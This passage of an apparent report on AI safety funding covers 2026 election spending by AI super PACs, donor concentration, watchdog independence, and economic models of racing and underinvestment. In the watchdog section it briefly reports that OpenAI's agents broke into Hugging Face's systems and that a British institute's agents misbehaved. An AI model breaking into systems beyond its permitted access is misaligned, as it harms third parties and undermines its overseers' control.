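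By Gage's figures, the safety side outspent the industry side by about 1.6 to 1. But super PAC filings don't capture everything. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports, citing an analysis by The Intercept, that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog says this breaks disclosure rules.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future therefore gained no ally by defeating Bores, and his loss may have done very little harm to Public First's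 cause.

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest outlay on a competitive general election race, and the candidate lost in November. All 11 candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were defeated. But groups choose their races, and that choice can greatly affect their record. Tomorrow Together was attacking Republicans in close contests in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

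Voters had their own reasons to be angry. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping Democrats, and local voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres. In an exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Such strong feeling would make it hard to detect the separate effect of a few million dollars of advertising.

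Election money could still affect policy by changing what candidates dare to say, which election results wouldn't show. If so, the effect was probably greatest early in the campaign, when Leading the Future looked unbeatable. By October it was spending $200,000 to support a co-sponsor of a bill that would require an AI kill switch.

None of this election spending belongs in a total for AI safety research, because it pays for campaigning rather than research. Donors also have to give it through channels other than charities, which American law bars from supporting or opposing candidates. The $44.4 million that the safety side spent on races is only about 2.5 per cent of what philanthropic funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

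### The charge that a few donors shape the debate

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. A month earlier he had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to bring about regulation that would hurt start-ups. Fortune (2025) reports that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to its development. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

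The October 2026 version of the map put the total at $2.879 billion, which includes both past grants and projected commitments. If a foundation has given $300 million and plans to give another $600 million over three years, a map that adds the two will show $900 million, though researchers and campaigners have received only a third of it. The distinction matters a lot because Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026 alone exceed $1 billion, equal to more than a third of the map's total.

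The map's figure is also a poor measure of political influence. Technical research grants, which don't fund lobbying, made up 45 per cent of Coefficient's AI giving in 2025. Its policy grants that year may have come to roughly $50 million, about an eighth of its AI giving.

Still, Weiss-Blatt is right that the money comes from very few people, since Coefficient provides most of it. If a legislator hears the same warning from ten organisations and one foundation funds eight of them, the legislator may think all ten reached it independently. The groups may sincerely agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because a funder will naturally choose people who share its view of the danger. It would be reasonable to expect them to name their main funders when they give advice.

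Sacks's stronger claim, that the donors created public distrust, fits the evidence badly. Many of the complaints listed in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), such as lost jobs, electricity prices and the water that data centres use, have little to do with catastrophe. People had reason to object to these without any persuasion from foundations worried about rogue AI.

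Defenders of the safety groups point to the scale of industry lobbying. POGO, a watchdog, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, and about $37 million since the start of 2024. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in the first quarter from 11 technology companies and their trade associations, a rate of $80 million a year.

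These sums are far below $2.879 billion, so the reply is wrong if it means that industry spends more overall. It is stronger if it compares only spending to influence policy. At $80 million a year, federal lobbying by 11 companies would exceed the $50 million that Coefficient may have spent on policy in 2025. But much of that lobbying concerned other subjects, such as privacy and children's use of social media, and Coefficient is not the only funder of policy work.

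AI companies don't all lobby for the same policies either. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report based on the Financial Times, puts Anthropic's lobbying at $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI's at $2.22 million. Anthropic has supported some of the rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation, but the election filings contradict this.

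### Scrutiny paid for by AI fortunes

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One of them, Redwood Research, depends on grants from Coefficient Giving. Stan worries that as more of this money comes from AI shares, independent scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with the companies' value.

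A donor may also have a reason to prefer gentle scrutiny. If a critical report lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 per cent, a donor with $10 billion in shares would lose $100 million, more than most watchdogs spend in a year. Even without a threat, a watchdog that expects its next grant from that donor may examine a different company or soften a conclusion.

The blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' handling of risk. Its main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and observes Anthropic's board meetings. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and contributes to its rating method. SaferAI has lowered some of its ratings, so its judgements haven't all been favourable. According to the post, an investor in a drug company would have to disclose a similar arrangement with the drug's evaluator,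 but no regulator requires this for AI.

A fall in share prices would be a more direct threat. A watchdog that gets 60 per cent of its budget from donors whose wealth is in AI shares would lose 48 per cent of its budget if the shares fell by 80 per cent and the donors cut their gifts in proportion. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely such a crash is within two years. One commenter reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, estimated 10 per cent, and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that safety funding would matter less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. That is only partly reassuring, because people would still be using the existing models, and companies short of money might cut their safety teams first.

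There are some safeguards against funders' influence. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Multi-year grants give a watchdog time to find other donors if a financial crash or a quarrel ends one donor's support. American foundations must list their grants in public tax filings, but charities can usually keep their donors' names out of theirs. Donors can't take back money they have given to a donor-advised fund, but they can still steer it away from critics.

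Public money does not depend on AI shares, but the state institutes have too little of it to replace private funding. They are also not fully separate from the privately funded groups. After its own AI agents misbehaved in July, Britain's institute planned an independent review and approached METR, one of those groups.

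## Why might companies and governments spend less than society needs?

Companies have good commercial reasons to pay for research that makes their models more reliable for customers. They have weaker reasons to pay for research that mostly benefits rivals or the public, or that guards against rare disasters. Governments have a similar problem, because a country that pays for safety research shares the benefits with the rest of the world. These arguments come mostly from economic theory, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

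### Benefits that go to rivals

A lab that finds a better way to detect deception in its models can't easily keep the benefit to itself, because other labs can read the paper, copy the technique or hire the researchers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that spillovers from safety research are probably large because it mostly produces knowledge, which spreads more easily than physical assets do.

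Suppose two labs can each fund a different safety project that costs $100 million. Each project saves the lab that funds it $60 million in accidents and repairs, saves the other lab $60 million, and spares the public $80 million of harm. The lab gets back 60 cents for each dollar it spends, while society as a whole gets $2.

| | B funds its project | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A funds its project | Both gain $20 million | A loses $40 million, B gains $60 million |
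| A doesn't | A gains $60 million, B loses $40 million | Neither gains anything |

Both labs would gain if both funded their projects. But whatever B does, A is $40 million better off keeping its money, and the same is true for B. So neither project goes ahead, and society misses out on a net benefit of $200 million.

If A's customers would pay an extra $50 million for a model with the new safeguard, A's benefit would rise from $60 million to $110 million, so A would fund the project even if B did nothing. B would still get its $60 million benefit for free. A spillover prevents a project only when the payer would gain less than the project costs.

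### Costs that come early

A research project costs the same however many people use the result. Suppose a $100 million project saves a lab $10 per customer. A lab with 12 million customers would save $120 million, so it would fund the project. If two labs had 6 million customers each, each would save only $60 million, and neither would fund it alone. Competition can therefore reduce safety research even if labs don't copy each other's work. Trout finds this effect in economists' models, but studies have reached conflicting results on whether concentrated industries control pollution better.

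The costs also come years before the benefits. If $100 million spent today prevents $150 million of losses in five years, a start-up whose investors expect a 15 per cent annual return will value that saving at about $75 million and turn the project down. A government that discounts the future at 3 per cent a year will value it at about $129 million and approve it.

Trout thinks these problems are worst for exploratory research, such as the search for AI designs with mathematical guarantees of safety. Refining an existing method is cheaper, and a lab can use the result in its next model.

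### Losses larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a lab worth $5 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the lab's own expected loss is only $5 million. A $20 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the lab four times what it saved. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for the damage it causes. If the government would rescue the company because the economy depended on it, the company would have even less reason to pay for the safeguard.

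Trout asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Many start-ups probably couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which was then worth about $60 billion, might have had to raise money from nervous investors. The same claim would be little more than 1 per cent of Anthropic's November 2026 valuation of $1.5 trillion. But a $10 trillion disaster would still cost almost seven times what the company is worth, and its shares would probably collapse when the news came out.

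Trout was surprised to find that limited liability is not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Owners also lose their future profits when a company fails, which can make them more careful if a lawsuit is the most likely cause of failure. But for a start-up that is losing money, falling behind its competitors is usually the more pressing danger.

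### The cost of falling behind

A month spent on safety can cost a lab far more than its researchers' salaries. If two evenly matched labs are competing for a market worth $100 billion, and a month's delay lowers one lab's chance of winning from 50 to 45 per cent, the delay costs that lab an expected $5 billion.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of such a race. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding disaster. When e, the enmity between teams, is 0, they don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

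If none of the n teams knows anybody's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of

s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent. The reason is that cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens less often in a crowded race. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely.

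In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race (UChicago Harris, 2026).

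For example, suppose two firms are racing, and a disaster would cost each of them $100 billion, whichever firm caused it. If one firm drops out, the other still has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so the first expects to lose $30 billion. If the first firm stays in, the risk rises to 35 per cent, but it also has an even chance of winning $20 billion if nothing goes wrong. Its expected loss is $28.5 billion, so it stays in, even though both firms would be better off if neither raced.

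The same model is a reason to be cautious about limiting computing power. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it safer or more dangerous depending on the size of the market. UChicago Harris explains that when there are only a few firms, more resources may let each of them work on safety as well as speed.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two motives for racing: the first lab to arrive wins a prize, and each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. The main example assumes three labs, a race lasting 18 months and a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 per cent. The contest for the prize explains 65 per cent of that gap, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two motives, or 44 per cent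 if the assumed risk is 25 per cent. Gan took the risk and the length of the race from a scenario, so the model can't show how likely a catastrophe is.

Even selfish firms can have reason not to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader that gets too far ahead of safety knowledge pauses. Faster progress in safety makes this restraint easier to sustain, a benefit of safety research that a count of prevented accidents would not include.

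Information about rivals has opposite effects in two of these models. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with two teams, letting each see the other's capability raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead. But these teams choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so hidden progress makes restraint harder. This second model seems closer to the AI industry, where labs release new models every few months.

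In all four models, being ahead is valuable. An essay on the legal site Lawfare disputes how valuable it is, arguing that rivals quickly copy AI knowledge and that AI products have few of the network effects that protect a market leader. If so, companies have less to gain from racing ahead. But easy copying would also worsen the spillover problem, because rivals can copy safety methods too. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may even release products too late because they are waiting to learn from their rivals' experiments.

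### Rivalry between governments

Safety research is a public good between countries too. Suppose a $1 billion programme would prevent $10 billion of expected damage worldwide. A country that would suffer 3 per cent of the damage would save only $300 million, so it has no selfish reason to pay for the programme alone, while a country that would suffer 25 per cent would save $2.5 billion and so has a reason to pay. Small countries can therefore wait for large ones to pay, or they can share the cost, as the backers of the British-led Alignment Project do.

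The historian Niall Ferguson describes a race between superpowers alongside the one between companies (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). A superpower that fears falling behind may be reluctant to slow down for safety even if it could easily afford the research. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post that disputes this description of the race, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that a safety treaty would be very unstable because "breakout" would be too easy. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a large enough shared danger could sustain restraint.

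The fear of falling behind is a stronger argument against slowing AI development than against funding safety research. A government can publish a method for detecting deceptive models without giving its rivals a more capable model. But some safety methods also improve capabilities, and safety research uses researchers and chips that could have gone to building more capable models.

### Safety that customers pay for

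The strongest evidence against general underinvestment is that companies have spent heavily on some kinds of safety research. For example, Trout says labs have extensively refined training on human feedback, the alignment method that helped turn chatbots into products. Models that invent facts are hard to sell to customers such as banks, and Trout expects a company that solved hallucinations to gain a large advantage over its rivals.

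Business customers care about AI risks. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to companies adopting AI, and report that some suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. A supplier that has promised to pay for accidents has a direct reason to prevent them. The American think tank CNAS (2026) expects government and business buyers to be more cautious than consumers, who often can't judge a product's risks.

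Competition can lead companies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Bad advice about cancelling a booking loses an agency money and damages its reputation. The agencies generally spend more on preventing such errors than would be best for their combined profit, partly because a safer chatbot wins business from rivals. The supplier may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't capture all the benefit of a safer model. Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophic risks.

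Companies therefore probably fund research on frequent failures that customers notice, such as hallucinations, unreliable code and agents that delete files. They also fund some security and monitoring, and interpretability research when they hope to use it to fix their own products.

Companies are much less likely to fund research on rare catastrophes, on harm to people who aren't their customers, or on long-term questions unconnected to a product. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When somebody uses an AI system to make fake intimate images, the victim isn't the one paying for the system. Models that labs use only internally have no outside customers to complain about them.

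Trout argues that labs neglect catastrophic risks, citing reports that they rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted society to give safety research higher priority. When the question's examples of safety research included work on biased decisions, about as many wanted a higher priority, but fewer chose "much more". This result fits Trout's argument, but the survey measured opinions, not the return on more research.

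### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | Problem it addresses best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Spillovers and early costs | Delay is still costly in a race |
| Shared research | Spillovers and fixed costs | Rivals have to agree on it |
| Liability | Harm to people who aren't customers | Can't take more than a company owns |
| Compulsory insurance | Limited liability | Insurers have no AI catastrophes to learn from |
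| Mandated safety spending | Low priority within a lab | Labs can relabel other work |
| Common limit on speed | Racing | Has to cover every serious competitor |

Either of the first two remedies would work for labs A and B. A $50 million grant for each project would turn a $40 million loss into a $10 million gain for whichever lab took it. If the labs instead split the cost of one project, each would pay $50 million and save $60 million. However, a funder giving grants may not know what a lab would have paid for anyway.

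Other industries have shared safety work successfully. American car insurers jointly fund a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, power companies realised that one careless operator could ruin them all. They set up a body to inspect plants and spread good practice, and later tied premiums at their jointly owned insurer to the body's findings. AI companies also share a reputation, but to work together on safety they would need to comply with competition law and trust each other enough to share what they know.

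Trout would use compulsory insurance to create such a body. Only a few frontier developers would have to buy it, and it would cover specific catastrophes up to a limit of $2 billion or more. Developers couldn't insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse such large policies, which would push the developers to form a joint insurer. That insurer could charge careless developers more and pay for safety research, because its owners would share the benefits. For smaller policies, Trout expects insurers to charge 6 to 10 per cent of the amount covered each year. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year.

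Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company didn't fund the research. Sceptics can also point out that the nuclear industry already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened. No insurer could pay out after a disaster large enough to destroy it.

Requiring labs to spend more on safety would do little to stop them racing. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every lab puts into safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 per cent, because the labs still race. One lab slowing down alone also achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow only part of the way. In the model, labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. But real labs keep secrets and publish late, and foreign rivals would read the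 findings too.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public AI project, mergers or binding commitments to go slower could help in some circumstances. Bueno de Mesquita also sees a commercial reason for AI companies to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone lets a company spend more on safety without falling behind its rivals.

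## How much spending would be enough?

Nobody knows how much would be enough, because nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety work lowers the risk of disaster. Economists' answers range from nothing to almost everything people consume. The best-known estimate, from the Stanford economist Charles Jones, is that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. The calculation behind this figure seems to overstate the benefits about tenfold. Spending $10 billion a year is much easier to defend, and would still be more than four times the highest estimate of the whole field's funding in 2025.

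### Jones's model

Jones's paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from a selfish person who wants to consume now but also wants to go on living. AI poses a single danger, which comes at the end of a period of about ten years and either kills everybody or passes. Until then the person can spend part of an income y on mitigation, meaning anything that makes the catastrophe less likely. If x goes on mitigation, the person consumes the rest, c = y − x, and chooses x to maximise

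u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, which falls as x rises, and V is the satisfaction over the rest of the person's life. The factor β reduces V slightly because V lies in the future.

Spending is at its best level when the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done if the person had consumed it. In symbols, u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV. If s is the share of income that goes on mitigation, this becomes

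s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. American officials value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth around 180 years of consumption. Jones combines this with a 1 per cent risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, both of which he considers cautious:

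0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

An effectiveness of 0.01 is very low. A country that raised its spending by 1 per cent would lower a 1 per cent risk only to 0.9999 per cent.

For his main results, Jones assumes a curve with diminishing returns:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The starting risk is δ₀, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline case, the starting risk is 1 per cent and spending can remove half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, leaving a total risk of 0.75 per cent, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 per cent.

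| Case | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Half the risk (0.5%) | 8.3% |
| Twice the risk (2%) | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time until the danger arrives. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 per cent of the runs, because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly reduced it.

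These numbers come from a working paper of March 2025. The published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most cases, which Gilson (2026) converts to more than $310 billion a year in an article for Stanford's business school. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," Jones says in that article. In slides from August 2025, Jones made a more modest case for spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion.

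### Checking the sum

The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own figures. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to somebody whose life is worth $10 million. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years comes to $134,000. That is more than the value of removing the whole risk, yet the spending only cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000.

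The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. The model treats ten years of spending as one period but values a life in single years of consumption, so it overstates the value of survival relative to spending about tenfold. Jones multiplies the effectiveness of spending by the value of the lives it could save, and recommends spending something if the result is above 1. His baseline result is 3, but with consistent units it is 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. The same correction would make zero the best amount in most of the simulations, and would reduce the 1.8 per cent in the simple example to 0.18 per cent a year, or about $56 billion.

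If the risk is higher, the case for very large spending holds again. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. At a risk of 5 per cent, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8 per cent of GDP.

An easier question is how effective the spending would have to be. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent, a life is worth $10 million, and the 340 million people in the United States pay for ten years of mitigation.

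| Spending per year | Cost per American over ten years | Risk must fall from 1% to |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $290 | 0.997% |
| $100 billion | $2,900 | 0.97% |
| $310 billion | $9,100 | 0.91% |

Counting only lives saved in the United States, the programme is worth its cost at $10 billion a year if it removes about 0.3% of the risk. At $310 billion a year, it has to remove about 9%. Someone could reasonably believe that safety work would achieve the first reduction but doubt that it would achieve the second.

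The table tests whole programmes, so a $100 billion programme could pass even if its last $50 billion achieved nothing. A government would have to apply the same test to each increase in spending.

### What the money would buy

Jones had no measurements of how effectively spending reduces risk, so the simulations assume that spending a full year's GDP removes between 0 and 99 per cent of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. That is a fair way to represent ignorance, but the results still rest on guesses, even when averaged over 10 million simulations.

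"Mitigation" also covers much more than research. Jones took inspiration from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Most of that 4 per cent was economic activity lost because people stayed at home. The equivalent for AI would be to develop or use it more slowly. If a delay cost the economy $200 billion and the country spent $5 billion on research in the meantime, mitigation in the model would total $205 billion.

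Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out in his slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development, so it is hard to separate spending on safety from slowing AI down. He also finds it less clear what the investment would consist of than it was in the pandemic. For comparison, he puts American spending on preventing climate change, a threat with more predictable trends, at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent.

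One per cent of GDP, or $310 billion, could not all be spent on salaries. At $600,000 per person, it would employ more than 500,000 people, while the 2025 count of full-time AI safety workers was about 1,100. Jones's figure does not measure how large research budgets should be.

The size of the risk is disputed too. Lashkari notes that people estimate small probabilities badly and that how a question is framed can change their answers. He also quotes critics of the survey, including Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who attributes it to effective altruists with an interest in the result. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering what it would gain by harming or helping them. If a misaligned system would leave people alone half the time, the benefit of preventing misalignment would be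 half as large.

The value of life may not apply to extinction either. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares it with spending on asteroid defence, which also protects everybody at once. She estimates that American efforts since 2015, including a mission that deflected a harmless asteroid, cost at most $3 billion and cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by about 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that is an expected 4,080 lives saved, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million, because the survivors in his model will be ten years older.

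Americans spend about a tenth of what the official value of life would imply on asteroid defence, although in a 2023 poll only 9 per cent thought NASA should not work on it. Chevalier suggests that people may really care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or that they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. If the second explanation is right, the low spending on asteroids is a mistake and should not guide spending on AI safety. She also expects countries to leave the cost to one another, and with AI, a country could undo others' work by speeding up development while they slow down.

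### Growiec and Prettner's larger numbers

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, updated April 2026), Growiec and Prettner compare a world without transformative AI to one in which such AI takes over most decisions. In the second world, either consumption grows by as much as 30 per cent a year instead of 1.75 per cent, or everyone dies. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for the faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk.

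The answers depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists express as a number θ. If θ is 1, doubling somebody's consumption adds the same satisfaction however rich they already are. Above 1, satisfaction has a ceiling, so being very rich is not much better than being comfortable. In Growiec and Prettner's main example, a planner who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year would accept a risk of immediate extinction of up to 45 per cent if θ is 1, 0.28 per cent if it is 1.5 and about 0.001 per cent if it is 2. They prefer values above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support, though nobody has measured the right value for decisions about human extinction.

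They calculate the planner's willingness to pay using θ = 1, which gives lower answers than the values they prefer. To remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year for ever. The boom makes this less absurd than it sounds, because with growth of 30 per cent a year, somebody who gave up seven eighths of their consumption would be back at today's level in about eight years. Even with a 1 per cent risk at the start and another 1 per cent fifty years later, the planner would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption a year.

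Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". Their evidence for current spending is old, including $50 million for 2020 and about 400 workers for 2022, but newer figures would still be tiny next to 10 per cent of consumption. A bigger problem is that they estimate the value of removing the risk completely, without modelling what research achieves. Even if removing the risk were worth that much, research that didn't reduce it wouldn't be worth funding. Their result shows that the stakes could justify almost any budget, but whether the spending would be effective remains an open question.

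A 2026 extension of Jones's model adds concern for strangers. People in it divide their income between consumption, foreign aid that saves lives, and AI safety. The amount that countries give in such aid shows how much they care about strangers. Because preventing extinction would save about 8 billion people, even slight concern greatly increases how much is worth spending on AI safety. In Jones's simple example, the amount rises from 1.8 per cent of GDP to about 4 per cent.

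This approach is appealing because it requires governments only to be consistent, without any new moral commitments. But it starts from Jones's figure of 1.8 per cent, so it has the same weaknesses. Aid budgets are also an uncertain measure of concern, because governments give aid partly for diplomatic reasons and several have recently cut it.

### A third of AI research budgets

Setting safety spending as a fixed share of research budgets avoids the need to estimate the value of a life. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a category closer to the broad definition of safety than the narrow one. If frontier labs spent $30 billion on research in 2025, a third would be $10 billion. If they all devoted the same share to safety as Anthropic, 6 per cent, the total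 would be $1.8 billion.

A share has practical advantages over a fixed sum. It grows with the industry, so nobody has to renegotiate it every year as compute spending quadruples. If it binds every lab, it also puts none at a competitive disadvantage.

However, nothing in the call shows that a third is better than a fifth or a half. The right share could also change as AI improves. If capability spending doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion and makes every safety project twice as valuable, the right safety budget might rise from $100 million to $400 million. The right share would then have risen from 1 to 2 per cent of capability spending, and a rule that fixed it at 1 per cent would provide too little.

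Labs can also reach a required share by relabelling existing projects. Suppose a lab devotes 6 per cent of its research to safety alone and 30 per cent to projects that improve both safety and products. By counting both as safety research, it could claim to have passed a third without starting any new projects. OpenAI reportedly never delivered the 20 per cent of its existing compute that it had pledged to safety research, which shows that a promised share can mean little if nobody audits it.

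### The comparison with nuclear power

Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, compared AI with nuclear power in 2026. Nuclear research budgets don't provide a clear safety share for AI to copy, although nuclear power is a dangerous technology whose builders accept that safety will take up much of the cost.

The European Union's Euratom research programme for 2021 to 2025 had a budget of €1.38 billion. About €583 million was for fusion research, which aims to develop a new energy source. Another €266 million was for research outside the European Commission on fission, safety and radiation protection, and €532 million was for the Commission's own research centre, which works largely on nuclear safety, security and safeguards. Safety's share of the total budget is at most 19 per cent if only the outside research is counted, and up to 58 per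 cent if the Commission's centre is included. Nearly all of the non-fusion budget could count as safety spending.

The share is so high partly because reactor companies pay for much of the development themselves, outside the programme. Nuclear power is also a mature technology, and most of the industry's safety spending goes on thick containment buildings, backup cooling, trained operators and inspections, nearly all of which falls outside a research budget.

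The way nuclear regulators set standards is a better model for AI. American regulators use a benchmark of about one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Companies then have to spend whatever it takes to satisfy the regulator, and the amount differs between designs. AI has no equivalent yet, because nobody can calculate a frontier model's chance of causing a disaster the way engineers calculate the chance that three pumps will fail together.

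### Gan's model of compute

Gan asks how much computing power, rather than money, would be enough. The lab in Gan's model starts by using 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. The lab takes 18 months to go from an AI that can do a programmer's job to one that outperforms the top experts in every field. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI along the way.

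Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous. At the 5 per cent share, each month of work lowers that danger by about 8 per cent. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from watching the models a lab has released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so tripling the share raises the rate of learning by only about 37 per cent.

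If the compute for extra safety work comes from customers, Gan limits their loss to 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received during the 18 months. Customers give up their least valuable uses first, so they can lose 22 per cent of their compute before they lose 11.5 per cent of the value. Their share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 per cent, and the share for safety rises from 5 to 14.8 per cent.

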